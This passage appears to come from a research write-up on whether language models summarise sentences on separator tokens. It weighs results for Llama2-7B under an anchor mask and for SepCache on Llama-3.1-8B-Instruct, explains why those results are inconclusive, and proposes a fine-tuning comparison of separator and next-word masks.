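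Results from models not trained for this compression are more relevant to what ordinary models do, and two of them are poor. The original Llama2-7B scored 52.1% with the anchor mask, well below the 65.8% it scored with no examples. Tarasov and colleagues also tested SepCache, a version of SepLLM with a limited cache, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without training the model for compression. The model scored 10% on exact recall with SepCache and 100% with full attention.

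Neither result shows that the separators held no information. The anchor mask hides the text's first token from later sentences, and models can break down when they lose access to this token, which acts as an attention sink. SepCache discards older separators when it runs out of room, so the ones that followed the relevant facts may already have been gone. A separator could also hold plenty of information in a form that the model can't use without the original words.

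How fast a model adapts could be better evidence of whether ordinary models already keep summaries on separators. If they do, they should need less training to rely on separators than on other tokens that come just as late in the text. One could test this by fine-tuning copies of the same model with two masks, one that keeps each separator and one that keeps the word after it, and comparing how quickly they recover. We can't make this comparison from the 200-step result for Llama-3-8B, because Chen and colleagues didn't fine-tune a version that kept different tokens.
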